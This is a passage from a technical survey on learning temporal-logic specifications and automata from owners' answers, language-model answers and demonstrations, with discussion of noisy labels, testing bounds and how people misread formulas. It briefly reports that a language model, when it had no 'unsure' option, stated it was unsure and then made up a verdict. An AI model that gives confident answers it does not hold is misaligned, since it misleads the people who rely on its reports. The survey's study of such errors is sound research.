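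Shah and colleagues look for two kinds of contradiction. Preferences can form a cycle, as when the owner prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They can also conflict with labels, as when the owner accepts p;d;p and rejects d, but prefers d to p;d;p. When a SAT solver finds no machine that fits the answers, the learner extracts an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all hold. It can then ask the owner to correct the answers that produced those constraints, or drop those answers and continue.

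The core does not show which answer is wrong. In the second example, any of the three could be the mistake, so dropping all three may lose two correct answers. Shah and colleagues tested this method on Tomita language 6 with a simulated teacher that sometimes answered wrongly. As the error rate rose, the learner discarded more answers and needed more questions.

If the machine can be any size, labels on different traces never contradict one another, because the learner can add states to fit a wrong label.

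### Formulas that fit most of the answers

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) avoids such additions by looking for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen fraction κ of the traces. The method adapts Neider and Gavran's passive search with a SAT solver. The solver must satisfy the hard constraints, which make the result a proper formula. Each label is a soft constraint with a weight, and the weights add up to one.

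A MaxSAT solver satisfies all the hard constraints and as many of the soft constraints, by weight, as it can. The learner tries larger and larger formulas until the satisfied soft constraints have a total weight of at least 1 − κ. On common LTL patterns, this was faster than the exact method and gave smaller formulas, especially when some labels were wrong.

For example, suppose the owner follows H2 (every pickup has a delivery at the same step or later) but mislabels three of 100 rounds. An exact learner may need a much larger formula to fit those three labels. With κ at 5%, the learner can accept H2 despite the three wrong labels.

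But κ also lets the learner ignore real exceptions. Suppose the owner's rule is H4, which also requires at least one delivery, and only four of the 100 rounds are idle. H2 then misclassifies only 4% of the rounds, so the learner would return H2, or an even smaller formula, even though every label was correct. The weights could help, because an owner could give more weight to the verdicts they are sure about.

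### Lowering a candidate's probability

A learner can also keep the candidates that an answer contradicts and make them less probable. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, do this for a robot that learns to set a dinner table. (The first author is Ankit Shah, not the Ameesh Shah who led the work on preference queries.)

In their example, the robot considers two rules. The looser rule, with a probability of 70%, is to place the bowl and never the fork. The stricter rule, with a probability of 30%, also requires the plate to come before the bowl. The robot asks about the behaviour whose chance of being acceptable is closest to 50%. Both rules forbid placing the fork, and both allow placing the plate and then the bowl, so asking about either behaviour would not be informative. The robot therefore places only the bowl, which has a 70% chance of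 being acceptable.

If we assume that the person is wrong 10% of the time, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the looser rule by 0.1 and that of the stricter rule by 0.9 after each rejection. We then rescale the two so that they add up to one. One rejection lowers the looser rule from 70% to about 21%, and later answers can still restore it. Three rejections lower it to 0.3%. This low probability is reasonable if the three answers are independent, but far too low if the person made the same mistake three times.

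Shah, Wadhwania and Shah don't model human error in this way. They assume that people's assessments are perfect, although a contradicted formula keeps a small weight in their calculation.

In a test with 27 people, each person gave the robot two demonstrations and judged three of its attempts. The robot then set the table three more times for each person and made no mistakes. However, the formula it rated most probable was exactly right for only 16 of the 27 people. A robot can behave well under a formula that is too strict, because everything the formula allows is acceptable.

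In simulations, a robot that learned only from demonstrations, without asking questions, became confident in formulas that were often wrong. If several demonstrations happen to share a feature, the robot can mistake it for a requirement, and no number of good examples will show that other behaviour is also allowed.

### Teachers who don't know

Sometimes the owner has no answer to give. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) presents a learner that accepts "don't know". In its setting, several targets are equally good, and the teacher gives this answer when they disagree about a trace. For instance, an owner who doesn't care whether the robot sits idle could accept either H2 or H4, so "don't know" is the correct answer for an idle round, and the learner may return either formula.

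The teacher can also state that if one trace is acceptable, another must be too. A membership-respecting preference implies a fact of this form. Stan and colleagues intended such statements for a different use, proving that systems with any number of components are safe, and their teachers are programs.

The learner keeps a table like the one in L*, but leaves a blank for each "don't know" answer. A SAT solver then chooses which histories to use as states and fills in the blanks so that the table defines a DFA and satisfies all the "if" facts. If this is impossible, the unsatisfiable core shows which histories to add. Otherwise, the learner proposes the DFA, and the teacher either accepts it as one of the targets or gives a counterexample.

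In one test, the learner had to find a DFA that accepted everything in one set and rejected everything in another. It solved 98% of the problems in six seconds on average, while an earlier tool solved 96% in 24 seconds.

This method still needs every yes and no to be correct. It also treats "don't know" as permission for the learner to choose. But an owner who has a definite rule might say "don't know" because they could not see the recording clearly, and the learner could then choose the wrong formula.

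### A language model that answers for the owner

A language model could answer many of the questions that would exhaust an owner. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) combines a model's answers with demonstrations. A person describes the task in words, and the learner asks the model whether particular traces are acceptable. The model (Mixtral-8x7B) reasons in writing and must end with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

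The task was the one with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles, on a grid of eight by eight squares. The learner also received two demonstrations. After slipping into water, the robot takes a detour to dry off before it recharges, which suggests that the direct route was unacceptable. The learner uses such clues in a loop:

1. It asks the model about traces that distinguish small DFAs, ignores any "unsure", and proposes a DFA that fits the answers.
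2. It calculates how surprising the demonstrations would be if the robot were trying to satisfy this DFA.
3. It guesses labels for other traces that would make the demonstrations less surprising, and starts again with these labels added.

At the end, it returns the DFA with the best combination of small size and unsurprising demonstrations.

Without the language model, the learner never found a DFA that scored as well as the true one within the allowed number of rounds. With it, many runs found the true DFA, and others found one almost indistinguishable from it in that grid. Even when the description contained all three rules, the learner still needed 5 to 15 rounds with the demonstrations.

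Allowing "unsure" as an answer clearly improved the results. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up a verdict. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues print a transcript in which the model usually mentions only one rule before answering. The model accepts "recharge, then water" because the sequence includes a recharging tile, without mentioning lava or drying.

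### Mistakes that a model repeats

Asking a language model the same question again doesn't fix this kind of mistake. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini could recognize multiples of three by asking it 30 times about each of a set of binary numbers. For several numbers, it was wrong more than half the time. Asking more times about these numbers makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong.

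Their learner, CAPAL, is a version of L* that relies less on single answers. L* gives two histories different states as soon as one continuation leads to different verdicts. CAPAL compares the verdicts on many continuations. If a fraction η of the answers is wrong, the verdicts for two histories that belong to the same state should still differ on about 2η(1 − η) of the continuations, which is 18% when η is 10%. CAPAL gives the histories different states only if their verdicts differ clearly more often than that.

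This test is weak when two states differ on few continuations. In the two-state machine for H2, any later pickup or delivery leads both "clear" and "owing" to the same state. Of the 85 continuations with at most three steps, only the four without any pickup or delivery distinguish the two states. If 10% of answers are wrong, the expected disagreement is about 21%, which is hard to tell from the 18% that errors alone would produce.

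CAPAL therefore also needs equivalence queries. Chen and colleagues prove that it finds the right DFA with high probability if fewer than half of the answers are wrong and the teacher's counterexamples are always correct. When a counterexample conflicts with the model's answers, the learner uses the counterexample.

The table compares several ways of getting answers from GPT-4o about languages described in a sentence. It shows the share of wrong answers and the share of DFAs that each learner found exactly. LearnAnyway is an earlier learner that also uses counterexamples to correct wrong answers.

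| How the model answers | Wrong answers | L* | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% |
| After reasoning | 6.8% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| After reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 42.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| After reasoning, with similar examples | 4.7% | 53.6% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| By writing a program once | 1.3% | 67.8% | 78.6% | 92.8% |

Better answers helped at least as much as a better learner. Chen and colleagues describe a set of 200 DFAs, but the success rates are all multiples of 1/28, so they were probably measured on only 28 of those DFAs. If so, the difference between 67.9% and 71.4% comes from a single DFA.

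In the last row, the model turns the description into a program, which answers all the questions. This gave the fewest errors and needed only one call to the model. However, if the model misreads the description, every answer will be based on the same misreading, so there will be no inconsistency to reveal it.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a teacher that misses up to 10% of the errors in proposed DFAs. CAPAL still usually succeeded in 80–95% of runs, and in nearly all runs when it checked each proposal up to four times. But repeated checks helped this much only because the simulated misses were independent, and they reject that assumption for a language model's answers.

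### Counterexamples from the world and from people

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) uses CAPAL to control an agent in Minecraft. GPT-5.5 selects the relevant propositions from the 1,429 that the software can detect, then answers the membership queries. The agent learns one DFA for a skill, such as mining diamonds, and another for a rule, such as sleeping at night. It then combines them into a controller that accepts only what both accept.

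For skills, the game provides the counterexamples. If the DFA reaches an accepting state but the agent has no diamond, the DFA must be wrong. Chen and colleagues tested this by introducing errors into correct DFAs, and the game exposed about 94% of them on average, but only 49% for emerald ore.

The main comparison was between CEDAR and two agents that control the game by writing programs, Voyager and CodeAct. The agents had to make a diamond pickaxe, keep collecting diamonds and sleep at night. CEDAR found diamonds and obeyed the sleep rule in all five trials. The other agents never did both in the same trial, even with an added check that night must lead to sleep. They could start a long task and not reach the check until well into the night.

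There were only five trials, but the difference has a plausible explanation. CEDAR's controller tracks the rule at every step, whereas the other agents may treat sleeping as a task to do once.

The game cannot provide counterexamples in the same way for the rule itself, because nothing in Minecraft shows that the user wanted the agent to sleep. In demonstrations of how CEDAR learns rules, a person therefore supplied them:

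| Rule | Counterexamples from a person | States in the DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
| Mine only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

Even these short rules took several corrections. Chen and colleagues state that the comparison with the other agents used no human counterexamples. They did not test what happens when a person's counterexamples are wrong, but they warn that such mistakes can lead CAPAL to the wrong rule. The model can also leave out a proposition that the instruction depends on. The combined controller would then follow both of its DFAs perfectly and still ignore part of the instruction.

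### The language model as learner

A language model can also be the learner, with an exact program as the teacher, as in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026). The model sees labelled strings and proposes a regular expression. The program compares the expression with the target and returns strings on which the two disagree. It can also group similar counterexamples into one pattern, such as `S[0-9]#run`, which stands for ten strings.

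Before each new proposal, the model reviews why the last one failed. It then tests its new expression against all the examples so far and repairs it if necessary. Liu and colleagues compared this method with giving the model randomly chosen labelled strings. On the hardest expressions in their two collections, the success rates were 3.2% and 38.9% with random strings, and 38.1% and 74.1% with the full method. With counterexamples but no review or repair, the rates were 23.8% and 68.5%, so most of the gain came from the counterexamples.

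The 38.1% figure is for gpt-oss-120b, while GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 85.7% of the same group. Language models can therefore recover fairly complicated rules from good feedback, but the feedback here came from a program that had access to the target rule.

### What a model's answer is evidence of

Suppose two owners type the same sentence, "it should deliver what it picks up", but one means H2 and would accept an idle day, while the other means H4 and would not. A language model that receives only this sentence cannot tell the owners apart, so the learner cannot give both of them the right formula, however many questions it asks the model.

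The model's answers are evidence of what the description means and of what people who write such descriptions usually want. They are evidence of a particular owner's intention only to the extent that the owner stated it or wants what most people want. A learner that treats 50 answers as 50 independent observations of the owner will be far too confident, because all 50 depend on the same sentence and the same reading of it.

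The error rates for CAPAL don't measure this gap, because each target in those tests had a description that was meant to settle every case. A wrong answer meant that the model had misunderstood or miscalculated. Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but an incomplete description will still leave some cases unsettled.

Filling the gaps with common knowledge is often useful, because few owners would think to mention that the robot must not deliver a parcel into a pond. But Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that a language model can fill them incorrectly when a rule is unusual or counterintuitive, and that its biases could end up in the specification. They rely on demonstrations to correct such errors, which works because the demonstrations come from the person, like the human counterexamples in CEDAR.

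When the model answers "unsure" in L*LM, the learner moves on to another question. It would be better to pass the unsure question to the owner, for example when the description doesn't settle whether the robot may sit idle. The owner would then answer only the questions that the description leaves open, provided the model can recognize them. The transcript from L*LM, where the model answered after mentioning a single rule, suggests that it may not always do so. The learner could also record who gave each answer and use a method like MaxSAT to give the owner's verdicts more weight than the model's.

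## How does anyone know when the learned specification is right?

A learner can stop asking questions when no rival formulas remain, when its formula has passed a series of random tests, or when the owner has read and approved the formula.

| Reason to stop | What it shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No rival with a different meaning remains | The formula is equivalent to the target | The target is in the hypothesis class, every label is correct, and the search for distinguishing traces is complete |
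| Random tests find no error | The formula is probably wrong on few traces of the kind tested | The tests are independent and the owner labels them correctly |
| The owner approves the formula | The formula says what the owner means | The owner reads it correctly and thinks of the cases that matter |

### When no rival remains

Roy and Huang's learner stops this way when it compares its hypothesis with every remaining formula. The hardest assumption to check is that the hypothesis class contains the target, because the learner can detect that the target is missing only if no formula in the class fits the labels.

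The search for distinguishing traces can also fail. In the simulated environments, the learner skipped a rival formula if it found no distinguishing trace within 30 actions. Roy and Huang used a complete search to compare the final formulas with the targets and found that the limit had made no difference. A real owner has no written target to compare with, but could remove the limit and accept a longer search.

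### What random tests can show

Random tests work even if the target is outside the class of formulas the learner considers. The learner fixes its formula, draws P new traces at random and asks the owner to label them. One disagreement shows that the formula is wrong. If there are no disagreements, we can bound how wrong the formula is likely to be.

Let the error of a formula be the probability that it misclassifies a random trace, and suppose that this error is greater than ε.

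1. One random test then agrees with the formula with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The tests are independent, so all P of them agree with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴾ.
3. This is at most exp(−εP), because 1 − ε is never greater than exp(−ε).
4. If we set exp(−εP) equal to a small risk δ and solve for ε, we get ε = ln(1/δ)/P.

So if all P tests agree, the error is at most ln(1/δ)/P with confidence 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.

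| Tests without a disagreement | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

White and colleagues' participants gave 14 labels a minute when the clips were very short. At that rate, 3,000 labels take over three and a half hours.

The 95% applies to the testing procedure, not to any particular formula. If a learner produced only bad formulas, up to one in 20 could still pass, and every formula that passed would be bad.

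After a failed test, the learner can add the failing trace to its examples, find a new formula and test again. Each new test gives a bad formula another chance to pass, so later tests have to be stricter, which is why the tests for REMAP grow from 74 traces to 144. The numbers match a scheme that assigns half of the permitted 5% risk to the first test, a quarter to the second, and so on.

Wrong labels can make a correct formula fail its tests. If the owner mislabels 5% of traces at random, even a perfect formula has only a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 tests.

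### When the tests pass and the formula is wrong

Random tests worked well for Roy and Huang on free traces, where 30 tests already exposed 38 of the 44 wrong formulas that the three-rival shortcut had produced. In the environments, even 300 tests exposed only 21 of 135, and the results varied greatly:

| Environment | Wrong formulas | Exposed by 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Key-and-door puzzles | 15 | 15 |
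| Office | 105 | 6 |
| Taxi | 15 | 0 |

This is consistent with the bound, which guarantees an error of at most 1% after 300 tests. The estimated error of the undetected formulas was at most 0.2%, and a formula with an error of 0.2% has a 55% chance of passing all 300 tests.

The likely reason is that each test behaviour was a series of random moves, about ten on average. The office is a 12 by 9 grid divided by walls, so such a short random walk probably seldom fetches coffee and takes it to the right room, whereas a robot that plans would.

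The bound holds for any way of drawing the traces, so the owner could instead judge rounds that the robot plans under the learned formula. Sixty acceptable rounds, drawn independently, would show with 95% confidence that the owner would object to at most 5% of the robot's rounds. But the formula accepts all these rounds, so they cannot show whether it also forbids things that the owner would allow. The result also no longer applies if the robot's way of planning changes.

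Comparing all the rival specifications takes less effort than random testing if the target specification is in the class being searched, but random tests are more useful when the target may lie outside that class.

### Rules that differ only on impossible behaviour

Comparing all the rival formulas proves less when the learner can ask only about behaviours that can happen, because it cannot distinguish formulas that differ only on impossible ones. Roy and Huang call two formulas equivalent relative to an environment if every trace possible there satisfies both or neither. In their taxi example, p means that the passenger is in the taxi and g means that the passenger has reached the destination. The rules "reach the destination" (F g) and "pick up, then reach the destination" (F(p ∧ F g)) are equivalent in this sense.

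| Trip | F g | F(p ∧ F g) | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi picks up the passenger and delivers them | true | true | yes |
| The taxi picks up the passenger and never delivers them | false | false | yes |
| The taxi never picks up the passenger | false | false | yes |
| The passenger arrives without having been in the taxi | true | false | no |

Because the learner cannot ask about the last trip, a learner that prefers small formulas will tend to return the shorter rule even if the owner means the longer one. If passengers can later walk to the destination, and the software records g whenever they arrive, a taxi that follows F g can satisfy it by waiting for the passenger to walk.

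Only 30 of the 80 environment runs that compared every rival returned the target formula, compared with 85 of 100 runs on free traces. Some of the formulas returned by the other 50 environment runs may be rewordings of the target, while others may depend on what is possible in that environment.

Even a small change can matter, because each test environment has a fixed starting position. The office robot never starts at the coffee machine, so if f means "at the coffee machine" and g means "at the office", f ∨ F g and F g are equivalent in that environment. If the robot starts at the coffee machine instead, f ∨ F g accepts every round, including one in which the robot never moves. A preference for small formulas helps here, but in the taxi world the smaller formula may be the wrong one.

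A learner could prepare for such changes by keeping the rival specifications that it would otherwise discard as equivalent. When the environment changes, it could check which of them have become distinguishable and ask the owner about those.

### How people misread temporal logic

An owner who reads the formula might catch errors that the learner cannot. A taxi company that sees F g may notice that the rule doesn't include picking anyone up. But people often misread formulas, even after training.

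In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people translate between LTL and English, in four rounds. Ninety students helped to produce the questions, which later went to 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. These three later groups were wrong 23%, 15% and 24% of the time when translating a formula into English, and 47%, 28% and 47% of the time when translating English into a formula.

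Several mistakes were common enough to suggest misconceptions, and they would matter for the delivery robot:

- **Weak "until".** Many people think that φ U ψ allows ψ never to happen. In one round, half of the students showed this misconception when they translated formulas. They might read Roy and Huang's rule, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), as allowing the robot to keep a parcel for ever if it picks up no others.
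- **Missing "always".** People write p → F d when they mean G(p → F d). The shorter formula checks for a pickup only at the first step.
- **"Eventually" as "the first time".** Asked to say that a light is on exactly once, some wrote the equivalent of F(d ∧ X G ¬d). This formula requires a last delivery but allows any number of earlier ones. Four of the researchers' answers contained a mistake of this kind.

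*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, also covered LTLf. The table shows the share of wrong answers. Someone guessing whether a trace satisfies a formula would be wrong 50% of the time.

| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 trained students, 2023 | 1.9% | 16.0% | 21.1% |
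| 18 trained students, 2024 | 2.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% |
| 24 people from a research symposium and its circle | 8.3% | 19.8% | 33.7% |
| 31 beginners, before a lecture | 27.2% | 48.4% | 66.1% |
| 24 beginners, after a lecture | 19.9% | 39.2% | 63.3% |

Every group found traces easiest to judge and formulas hardest to write, but the groups are not strictly comparable. The beginners answered different questions, about LTL on infinite traces, and people at the symposium had only 15 minutes for the survey, though some finished it later.

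The ends of traces caused new errors. No finite trace with a red light satisfies the formula G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), because each red light requires another one two steps later. Seven answers got this wrong, for example by saying that a trace needs at least three steps. An owner could overlook the same problem in a rule that seems to require regular deliveries.

### Approving a whole specification

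To approve a specification, a person has to consider everything it allows. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people do this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because some plans lose" or "invalid because no plan satisfies the formula", so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

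Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants did lean towards "valid", and were usually right about valid formulas but usually wrong about formulas that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find one winning plan. Missing invalid formulas is a serious weakness in a final check, which is meant to catch formulas that allow too much.

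Participants saw some formulas as symbols, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Participants familiar with formal methods were slightly more accurate, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help people by having them work through examples. This is "active learning" in the classroom sense, in which the person learns. In a similar game, 55 participants each judged ten formulas as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would score 50%. Two of the three groups had to draw evidence for each answer. If they answered "valid", they drew three winning routes that satisfied the formula, and if they answered "invalid", they drew one losing route that satisfied it. One of these two groups also received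 feedback on whether its routes satisfied the formula.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the formula only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the differences between the groups were not significant. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time without a clear benefit.

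The routes suggest why. When a formula was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that satisfied it. The people who gave these wrong answers understood the formula well enough to follow it, but their three winning routes could not rule out a losing one.

Both teams conclude that formulas are not inherently easy for people to check, and for this task the evidence is convincing. But it may overstate the difficulty for an owner with a short formula. Participants had to work out all the consequences of a formula on a particular map. The formulas had 17 to 49 symbols in the first study and 43 to 97 in the second, while H4 has size eight. However, neither study found that complexity significantly affected accuracy, so a short formula may not be much easier to check.

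*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) offers more hopeful evidence. People with no training in logic used an interface to express LTLf queries about an agent's behaviour, and understood the results, though some struggled with the constraints and the number of options. But finding examples of a behaviour is easier than checking that a rule has no unwanted consequences.

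### Plain language or boundary examples

If the formula were translated into plain language, the owner would not have to read the symbols. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to explain which part of a requirement each part of a formula expresses, and discusses drawing formulas as timelines. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) had students interpret formulas with and without descriptions written by a language model, then used the results to revise the model's prompt.

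The English text in Siu and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution about translations. A translation can also hide a distinction the owner needs to see. "It should deliver what it picks up" is a fair summary of all four readings of that instruction, so an owner who approves this sentence has not chosen between them. More precise translations can be hard to understand. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) generate English from formulas mechanically, and they call wording such as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds" confusing and unnatural.

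Boundary examples avoid the translation by showing traces on which the formula and a close alternative disagree. The tutor already uses similar examples with students. It creates wrong answers by applying common misconceptions to a correct formula. When a student picks a wrong answer, the tutor shows a trace on which the two formulas disagree. By April 2025, roughly 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. The most common misconception was leaving out "always".

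The same method could check a learned specification. If the learner returns H2, which is G(p → F d), three likely mistakes lead to these alternatives:

| Mistake | Alternative | Trace to show | H2 | Alternative's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G is missing | p → F d | idle step, then p | rejects | accepts |
| F is missing | G(p → d) | p;d | accepts | rejects |
| F replaces the first G | F(p → F d) | idle step, then p | rejects | accepts |

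Two questions are enough to rule out all three alternatives, none of which the owner has to read. The pick experiments support this approach, since people chose correctly more often by judging examples than by reading the candidates. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) also have users accept or reject traces that divide the remaining candidates evenly. On five sets of safety-critical requirements, their tool was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier tools and reduced manual validation work by a factor of up to 10.83.

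Boundary examples are less useful after a learner has compared every rival formula, because the owner's labels have already ruled out these three alternatives if they were in the class. A second answer can still reveal an earlier mistake. The examples are more useful when a person or a language model wrote the formula, or when the learner stopped early.

For rules about quantities, Hurley and colleagues suggest generating behaviours that barely satisfy an STL formula. If the rule tells the robot to stay one metre from the stairs, the owner could watch it pass at 1.01 metres. If that alarms the owner, they learn that the limit is wrong without having to read the formula.

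## Does a learned specification capture what a person values?

A successful learner recovers the formula that the teacher's answers follow, which may or may not be what the teacher cares about. Chen and colleagues are optimistic. They write that formal specifications are "expressive enough to capture the richness of human values". For an owner's answers to reveal their values in this way, at least four things must be true:

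- The propositions record everything that matters to the owner.
- Every behaviour is either acceptable or not, and the owner's verdict on it does not change.
- The owner's answers express what they value.
- Some specification in the hypothesis class matches those values.

### How each condition can fail

Suppose the owner wants the robot to enter a bedroom only if the person inside agrees, but the software records only k, "the robot knocks", and b, "the robot enters a bedroom". The trace k;b is the same whether the person says "come in" or "go away". The owner accepts one recording and rejects the other, so the learner receives both labels for a single trace and no formula fits. If all the recordings show the person agreeing, the labels don't conflict, and the learner may return a formula that only requires knocking before entering. A learner that tolerates mistakes may return the same formula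 by treating the owner's rejection as an error.

An engineer could add a proposition for "the person says yes". This solves the problem if a spoken yes is what matters, but a small child may not understand the question, and a guest may feel unable to refuse. Some learners can adjust their own propositions. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) presents a method that learns the parameters of the propositions together with the formula. A method like this can find a region's boundaries, but somebody still has to decide what the robot should measure.

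The second condition fails when verdicts depend on how the learner asks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite survey research in which changing the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. An active learner chooses each question based on earlier answers, so two runs with the same owner could ask questions in different orders and return different formulas, each consistent with all the answers from its own run. Many standards also have no sharp boundary. An owner may be content with a parcel 20 minutes late and annoyed by one 40 minutes late, without having an exact limit in mind. The learner will still infer an exact limit, because it accepts only yes-or-no answers.

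The third condition matters when, for example, a warehouse employee labels the recordings by accepting whatever company policy allows. The learner may identify the policy exactly, but the labels don't show whether the employee thinks the policy is good.

The fourth condition can fail for ordinary values. Suppose a house has two flats, and the owner wants the robot to make the same number of deliveries to each. No DFA can check this on traces of every length, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit and a DFA has only finitely many states. LTLf cannot express the rule either, since every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA. A DFA can check that the difference never exceeds three, using eight states, one for each difference from −3 to 3 and one for failure.

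Other values concern more than one trace. To check that the robot treats two residents alike, we need to compare what it does for one with what it would have done for the other, so no single trace is acceptable or unacceptable on that ground. Chen and colleagues' claim therefore seems too strong for the automata they learn, though automata can express many useful tasks and safety rules.

### What reward learning assumes instead

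Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from comparisons and produces a numerical reward. As Rahmani and Fu note, most RLHF methods use the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two behaviours, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal rewards give each behaviour a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward behaviour a chance of about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. The learner looks for the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. An odd answer therefore shifts the rewards a little, whereas it can eliminate the true specification if the learner assumes that answers always respect membership.

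But the model depends only on differences between rewards, so here too comparisons cannot show how good a behaviour must be to be acceptable. The model also cannot represent goals that a person is unable to rank.

Rewards and formulas also differ in what they can express. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of policies each can produce. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. They looked at whole rankings because training often fails to find the best policy, and the objective then has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

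A reward on single steps has trouble with choices that must match. Suppose the robot picks up either Ana's parcel or Ben's, then goes to one of their two doors, and the description of its situation at the doors does not include which parcel it is carrying. Each pickup and each door earns a fixed reward:

- The two correct rounds earn (Ana's parcel + Ana's door) and (Ben's parcel + Ben's door).
- The two wrong rounds earn (Ana's parcel + Ben's door) and (Ben's parcel + Ana's door).

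Both pairs add up to the same total, so the correct rounds cannot both earn more than the wrong ones. A formula or a reward machine can handle this, as with the drying rule, and so can an ordinary reward if the description of the situation includes the missing fact. The reward models used to train chatbots usually score a whole response together with the conversation before it, so they can also take earlier steps into account.

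Subramani and colleagues also found a preference that a temporal-logic formula can express but a reward machine cannot. Suppose a robot runs for ever, and at each step it takes a dangerous shortcut with probability ε. Unless ε is zero, it is certain to take the shortcut eventually. The formula "never take the shortcut" therefore ranks the policy with ε at zero above all the others, which it treats as equal. A reward machine's total discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less, changes continuously with ε. If it is the same for every ε above zero, it must also be the same at zero, so it cannot rank the safe policy above the rest.

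An owner probably would not want this ranking, because it treats a robot that takes the shortcut once a century as no better than one that takes it every hour. The difference also disappears on rounds of limited length, because the chance of never taking the shortcut in ten steps is (1 − ε)¹⁰, where ε is the chance of taking it at each step, and this also changes gradually.

A single temporal-logic formula cannot strictly rank a quick delivery above a slow one and a slow one above none. Without randomness, each behaviour either satisfies the formula or does not, so at least two of the three must tie. A formula also cannot express "good enough" reliability. Policies rank by their probability of satisfying it, so 99% is always better than 96%, even for an owner who only asks for 95%. Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 methods is both highly expressive and easy to optimize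 with current techniques.

### Norms as formulas with weights

One way to get more than two levels out of temporal logic is to assign weights to several formulas. This idea comes from research on robots that follow moral and social norms. Kasenberg argues in *Inferring and Obeying Norms in Temporal Logic* that robots should be able to learn norms from instruction and from watching others, and to obey several norms that may conflict.

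*Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* represents each norm as an LTL formula with a weight for its importance. Norms conflict when the probability of obeying all of them is zero, and the robot then looks for the least bad course of action. For example, a care robot might have the norms "stay out of bedrooms at night" and "bring medicine when it is due". If medicine is due in a bedroom at 3 a.m., the robot must break one of them. If the weights are 1 and 3, and the robot adds up the weights of the norms it breaks, the total is 1 for entering the bedroom and 3 for withholding the medicine.

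Both the formulas and the weights can be learned by observing behaviour. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) infers LTL formulas from an agent's behaviour. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz start with a given set of norms and compute their weights from what the agent does. If a carer regularly brings medicine at night, this method would presumably give the medicine norm a high weight.

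Explicit norms also allow a robot to explain itself. Scheutz and Little argue that a robot with only a learned reward cannot refer to norms to justify breaking one, which makes reward learning unsuitable where people expect explanations. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating justifications for norm-related agent decisions*, translate temporal-logic statements into English clauses for such explanations. A person can dispute "I came in because the medicine was due" more easily than a reward value. However, a robot that inferred the wrong norm would explain itself just as fluently, because the explanation reports whatever norm the robot has.

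### Why behaviour does not reveal values on its own

The carer may also enter bedrooms at night out of carelessness. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without further assumptions, no amount of observation can settle whether such behaviour reflects what a person values.

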